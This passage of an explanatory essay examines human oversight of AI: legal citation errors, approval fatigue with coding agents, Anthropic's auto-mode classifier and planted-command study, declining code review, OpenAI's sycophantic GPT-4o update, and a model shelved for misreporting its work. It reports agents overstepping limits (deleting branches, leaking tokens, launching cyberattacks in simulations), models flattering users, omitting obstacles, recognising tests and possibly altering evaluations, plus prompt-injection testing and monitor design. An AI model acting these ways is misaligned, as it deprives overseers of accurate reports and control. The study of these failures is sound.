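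| The case exists, but the filing misrepresents it | 26% | Reading the judgment and understanding the argument |

On these figures, simple automatic searches could find almost three quarters of the errors. The true share is probably lower, because opponents and judges notice a missing case more easily than a distorted one. In the Qatari bank case, 27 of the 45 citations were to real cases that a search would have found, but many of those cases did not support the argument or contain the words quoted from them. The Ayinde judgment also makes a small error about a real case, giving the penalty in Mata as $5,000 for each lawyer when the two lawyers and their firm shared a single payment.

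Davies's argument is much stronger for errors like these. Forey wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews a decision, but the section she cited says only that the council "may" do so. Both the Act and the section are real, so searching for them would not have revealed the error. A language model might have flagged the difference, but someone would still have to decide whether the model was right and how much of the claim still held.

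Davies could reply that a green tick beside each citation would make lawyers even less likely to read the cases. Skitka's students did check their gauges less carefully when a computer was also monitoring the gauges. But many of the lawyers caught so far had not read the cases anyway, so a citation checker would have had little effect on how much they read.

A more serious danger is that lawyers who can't find a cited case will just delete the citation. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up.

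## What approval prompts achieve with coding agents

Unlike a lawyer, who can take until the deadline to check a brief before filing it, a programmer working with a coding agent has to make decisions while the work is under way, and each action she approves takes effect at once.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a login page. The model proposes an action, such as searching the project for the relevant file. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes another action. This continues until the model outputs a question or a message that the work is finished, or until the programmer interrupts. The AI company Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

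Some actions do harm that doesn't show in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. To guard against such harm, Claude Code in manual mode reads and searches files freely but needs the programmer's approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Programmers who are asked to approve many routine actions may start paying less attention, a problem called approval fatigue.

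### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But when Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession matters more than it seems to. Let p be the share of requested actions that are dangerous. As with the insurance clerk, c is the share of those that the programmer catches, and f the share of harmless requests that she rejects for any reason. Then

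approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who catches all the dangerous ones has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than one who catches none, provided both reject harmless requests equally often. The approval rate is therefore almost no help in estimating c. The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that people became more careless either, because the posts do not explain how Anthropic calculated either figure, and the models may have been making fewer unwelcome requests by August.

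The rejected plans are more informative because they show that users of the same product do refuse when the question is worth their time. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and they know better than the model what they wanted. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a different one, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

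Measuring c requires planted errors, which Anthropic used in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

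The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI classifier that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
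| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, although the second figure rests on just six cases.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late figure may partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

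Programmers at work might do better than the testers, who had nothing to lose in a practice environment. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The post does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it gives no value for f.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers when it runs longer without stopping, and the company presented the test as part of its case for removing most prompts. An independent repeat of the test with programmers working on their own code would be stronger evidence. Still, those programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check, and a modest bias in the test could not explain that gap.

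### Letting a classifier decide

The automatic check is part of what Anthropic calls auto mode. Anthropic says Claude Code in this mode can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

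The system uses a quick filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower stage to reconsider what the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

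In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier may have done better in the test with 1,053 people because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic said in March that someone who already reviewed every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode. By August it was arguing that few people review every action carefully.

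Two of its other results are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on the company's blog, describes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, serious accidents will be concentrated in manual sessions even if manual approval prevents some of them.

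The other result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks' average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the classifier can explain little of this result.

It may be fairer to compare auto mode with what users were already doing. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For those sessions, auto mode added a check where there had been none.

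On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for teams whose administrators had fixed a setting. Anthropic exempted large organisations on its Enterprise plan and customers using Claude through its programming interface or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers could opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, after giving administrators time to review it. On 22 October, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. In auto mode, the agent stops and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.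 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What experienced users do

Many users had moved away from approving each action while manual approval was still the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

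Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and watch for the moments that need them. These users may instead have simply come to trust the agent. The extra interruptions don't rule this out, because users in manual mode can reject an action at the prompt, while users with automatic approval can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as people switched modes, even if they objected no more often than before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who dislike the tool are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

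Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. These reasons do not suggest that users were mainly watching for danger.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found a similar pattern. When asked why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing a type of work with a type of action, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved the remaining requests without close review more often.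 In none of the comparisons was more autonomy associated with greater use of safeguards.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks was not associated with closer review. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, and it is not a mistake to approve a harmless action quickly.

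The evidence suggests that experienced users do pay attention, but mostly to whether the agent is doing the right job. This is sensible, since agents misunderstand tasks far more often than they delete databases. But it offers little protection against a destructive command, which can finish in less than a second, before anyone watching could interrupt. Agent turns can also outlast Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring. According to Anthropic, by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

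### Reviewing the code afterwards

If programmers watch less while the agent works, more depends on their review of the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They set limits in advance, agreed a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces and reviewed the code at the end.

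Developers found it hard to review the agent's code. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything because the agent might have changed other parts too. Some took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passed tests as proof that the code was correct. How thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let agents run freely on prototypes.

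Agents have improved since those interviews, but review has not become easy. In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to review when output grows quickly. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the shared code) at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company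 labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. Scaled to 100 pull requests in the earlier period, these percentages give roughly the following:

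| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. They also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author. But the amount of work grew while each reviewer's attention stayed the same, so the number of approvals without comment per reviewer doubled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

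The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not increase. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is a fair challenge to the assumption that less human review must mean worse code. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or people may not have been catching many. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and code that is becoming harder to maintain may not be reversed for years, if at all. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had many new projects, which suited the tools.

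*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused most of it. If so, an organisation might do better to check how those few people work than to impose more review on everyone.

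Review also depends on the ability to find errors in code, which programmers may no longer acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance. Those in the AI group who did well typically asked the assistant to explain things instead of only having it write the code, but they may have been better learners anyway.

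The assistant in this trial answered questions and wrote code on request, but did not act on its own as an agent does. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure how much people learn over months. The trial concerns failing to gain a skill, whereas the Polish endoscopists may have lost one they had. The result is still a problem for companies that rely on review, because the people who will review agents' code in ten years are learning to program now, and they seem to learn least about errors when the AI does the work.

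### Which decisions should reach a person

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and that this gate provides no oversight when approval is routine. The last claim is slightly too strong, since Anthropic's testers did stop 143 dangerous commands. But oversight does not increase in proportion to the number of prompts, and after the fiftieth, more prompts may reduce it.

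A classifier can make prompts rarer and more likely to matter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that need checking, and one is dangerous. Manual approval would produce 1,000 prompts. At the rates Anthropic measured on real actions, its classifier would flag about four harmless actions and have an 83% chance of catching the dangerous one. A programmer could read those few prompts properly, and about one flagged action in six would be dangerous.

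She might still not do so, because even fresh testers missed most of the planted commands. And if she can overrule the classifier, she can undo its correct refusals as well as its mistakes. Asking her is worthwhile when the answer depends on information that she has and the classifier lacks, which is often what she wanted. If a prompt shows only a line of code, she has to do the classifier's job. A better prompt would be "This will delete 14 branches, including three that colleagues are using. Did you mean those too?", because it is about her intentions and makes her think before she answers, as cognitive forcing does. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

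A programmer should also review the agent's plan, because correcting a misunderstanding there may save her from reviewing hundreds of lines of code that solve the wrong problem. However, the agent may not follow the plan, so approving it should not count as approving every action that follows.

A person, as well as the classifier, should also decide on actions that are hard to undo, such as changing live systems, deleting shared work or sending anything outside the organisation. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. In Vorwerck's account, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health does not let it send messages or emails without his approval. A few actions should require more than a quick click. Auto mode is designed never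 to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

Edits inside a project need no prompt if a programmer can see and reverse them before anyone uses the code. Someone should then review the changes that could do serious harm, with enough time to understand them, and leave much of the rest to automated tests and reviewers. Human review at this point can work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a maintainer, the person who decides what enters a shared software project, had rejected harmful code from an agent. In a study of one company, He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Review had declined at that company, but the official measure of success, which counted merged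 pull requests, did not show it.

The engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for someone who chose to check live infrastructure by hand and has time to do it, but less so for a programmer whose employer gives her hundreds of prompts a day and then blames her for approving one she should have rejected. An employer that has seen Anthropic's figures knows she would probably have missed it.

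## Two release decisions at OpenAI

AI developers also rely on human approval. Before a release, their staff look at test scores, user trials and their colleagues' impressions, and decide whether the model is ready. Technical alignment depends on these decisions and on many smaller human judgements during training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a new model weeks before the planned launch.

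### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on good answers from people and other models. It then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. People at OpenAI chose these reward signals and decided how much each one counted.

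The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

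Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some invented numbers show how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job tomorrow, and the model can answer candidly or flatter her. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signals have a combined weight of w, the totals are

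candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.4. If OpenAI added one new signal with a weight of 0.25, the candid answer would still win by 0.75 to 0.675. If it added both signals at that weight, the flattering answer would win by 0.75 to 0.70. The real update was more complicated because the other changes OpenAI named concerned memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

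OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and three other checks looked at general behaviour.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
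| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had been part of its training. A model that had learned to flatter was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

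The expert testers, who were experienced model designers, did not name the problem either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of what it called "subjective flags", and chose to release it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked it for deeply personal advice.

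### What the testers' doubts were worth

Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over its hands-on testers. OpenAI also described the release as "the wrong call", though this is easier to say in hindsight. The company did not report how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and stopping every time would hold back many good models.

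Besides releasing the model or scrapping it, OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a week or two, asked the testers what felt off and written a test for it. An experienced tester's vague doubt is weak evidence that a model is bad, but a good reason to check what the tests have left out. OpenAI later concluded that its testers had noticed something its other measures had missed.

The company promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trial looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

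OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is closer to Chen and colleagues' proposal to reward whole sequences instead of single answers, but a user could be satisfied for years with a model that always agrees with her.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, in an article that Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking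 permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

These faults make a model harder to oversee, because a supervisor needs an agent to ask before it takes a risky step and to report accurately afterwards.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. A model that keeps trying will presumably also try more often to get around restrictions. Tests can measure both tendencies, but people have to decide how much of one to accept for less of the other. Somebody also had to set the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet", as Jain put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

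The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to stop a release, even at a bad time for the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day its rival Anthropic launched a new model. Releasing the model would have been unusually risky, because OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer and regulators and reporters were watching closely.

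But the 2026 decision does not show that experts' doubts can now outweigh good scores, because that time the tests counted against release. In 2025 the scores had favoured release while some experts were uneasy. OpenAI's promise to act on judgement alone would be tested only if a model did well on every measure and its testers still objected.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model and a smaller one released with it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

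This resembles the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although the quoted passage does not establish whether it is the same fault or how common it is. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch, because a user who never hears about an obstacle has no particular reason to look for one, like the insurance clerk whose summary left out a date.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when someone was evaluating it. A good score means less if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since nobody has shown how much this awareness changed the scores, but the awareness does make it riskier to decide a release on good scores alone.

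### How tired reviewers could mistrain a model

The GPT-4o update learned partly from what users liked. Mitchell and colleagues describe how something similar could happen with AI agents and the people who approve their actions. A tired reviewer starts to approve plans because they read smoothly. The developer counts her approvals as successes and trains the next model on them. That model learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next reviewer even less reason to stop and think. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval but want correct work.

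A second invented example shows when training would start to favour the wrong plans. Suppose an agent can produce a sound, detailed plan or a smooth, flawed one. An alert reviewer approves the sound plan 90% of the time and the flawed one 40% of the time. A tired reviewer, who dislikes long plans, approves the sound one 85% of the time and the flawed one 95% of the time. If tired reviewers do a share t of the reviews, the approval rates are

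sound plan: 0.90 − 0.05t

flawed plan: 0.40 + 0.55t.

The flawed plan gets more approvals once t, the share of tired reviewers, exceeds five sixths, or about 83%. That share is high, but it may be realistic, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. It would also tend to rise as flawed plans became more common and easier to skim.

Researchers have evidence for parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of planted commands after many prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those models. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated the conversations favourably. The GPT-4o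 update suggests that training on such ratings can make a model more agreeable, although OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. That feedback also came from ChatGPT users, not from tired people overseeing agents.

The complete loop is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and report no case in which overseers' fatigue made a later model worse. The loop would also depend on how heavily developers train on operators' approvals and whether they filter them first. Many developers are replacing human feedback with feedback from AI systems, which Mitchell and colleagues see as another reason not to count on people to correct models through training. That change would also weaken this loop, since an AI rater does not get tired, though it may have learned what people like from earlier human ratings.

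Their remedy is to check approvals against a separate measure of how well people are reviewing. For example, a developer could plant errors in an agent's work and discard the approvals of anyone who had just missed one.

### Five limits of human supervision

Fatigue is only one weakness in the human judgements that developers train on. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that people choose training data, state preferences between answers, audit finished systems and oversee them in use. It names five limits on how well people can do these tasks. The examples below are not from the paper.

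| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A user gives a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with her |
| Plural and contested values | OpenAI picks one default personality for 500 million people |
| Limited attention and throughput | A programmer stops reading prompts after the fiftieth |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Someone who quit her job on a model's advice cannot see how staying would have gone |
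| Expertise-limited verification | A rater who cannot follow a proof judges it by how convincing it sounds |

These limits need different remedies. Rest helps with attention, but a rested rater still cannot check a proof she does not understand, and even an expert cannot determine which personality OpenAI should give everyone. Voudouris and colleagues want research on how to "amplify" human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more work and exceed people's expertise.

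### Would better alignment make oversight unnecessary?

Some people expect better alignment to remove the need for all this supervision, and they have a point about routine approvals. The insurance clerk improved a poor model's results but worsened those of a better model, so a company with a very reliable model should probably ask people to approve much less.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute a second version of the argument, that preference training will solve the problem by itself because users can give low ratings to answers that make them careless. They reply that users instead favour fluent, agreeable answers. The GPT-4o update is good evidence for this, since users in the trial seemed to like a model that OpenAI withdrew days after releasing it.

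The larger difficulty is that someone has to establish that a model is aligned before anyone can safely stop watching it, and the model's own output is not enough evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines what could go wrong if AI agents did alignment research. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they use proxies, such as tests of honesty. They can misjudge what the results imply, and a person's approval of the research does not make it correct. In ordinary engineering, people can learn from failures after release, but the first serious alignment failure could be catastrophic.

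The paper also warns about combining evidence that is not independent. Two independent tests that each miss a fault one time in five will both miss it one time in 25. If they share a blind spot, they could both miss it as often as one time in five. OpenAI may have overestimated the strength of its evidence in this way in 2025, when its automated tests and user trial gave good results but neither had been designed to detect sycophancy.

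The day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore restricts what models can reach during training. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Much of the monitoring is automatic, but people still have to decide what a warning means and whether to stop. Mint reports that a new monitoring system flagged one agent's breach of internet restrictions within 15 minutes.

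AI systems are also taking over more of the research behind these decisions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervise the work. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities".

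Setting priorities takes up less of the work than research, but it includes some of the most consequential choices, such as whether anyone writes a test for sycophancy. People set priorities using what they know about the results. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments in ways that look like ordinary work. Researchers who no longer run experiments may find this harder to notice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about operators who no longer ran their plants by hand.

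### Outside evaluators and audits

OpenAI judged its own model in both release decisions. An outside evaluator has no stake in the launch date and may notice problems that the company's staff all miss.

Developers already let some outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. On 28 September the institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations much more often than two earlier models, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during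 the tests, so the figures do not reflect what ordinary users would see. The institute could test the model and publish its findings, but OpenAI decided whether to release it.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could see more than a finished model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. To catch the GPT-4o problem, such an evaluator would have needed to hear the testers' doubts and have the power to delay the release or at least publish an objection.

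A company can abandon a pledge, and the audits that US developers have accepted are also voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. But the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Florida's attorney general has sought a stronger measure, asking a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable.
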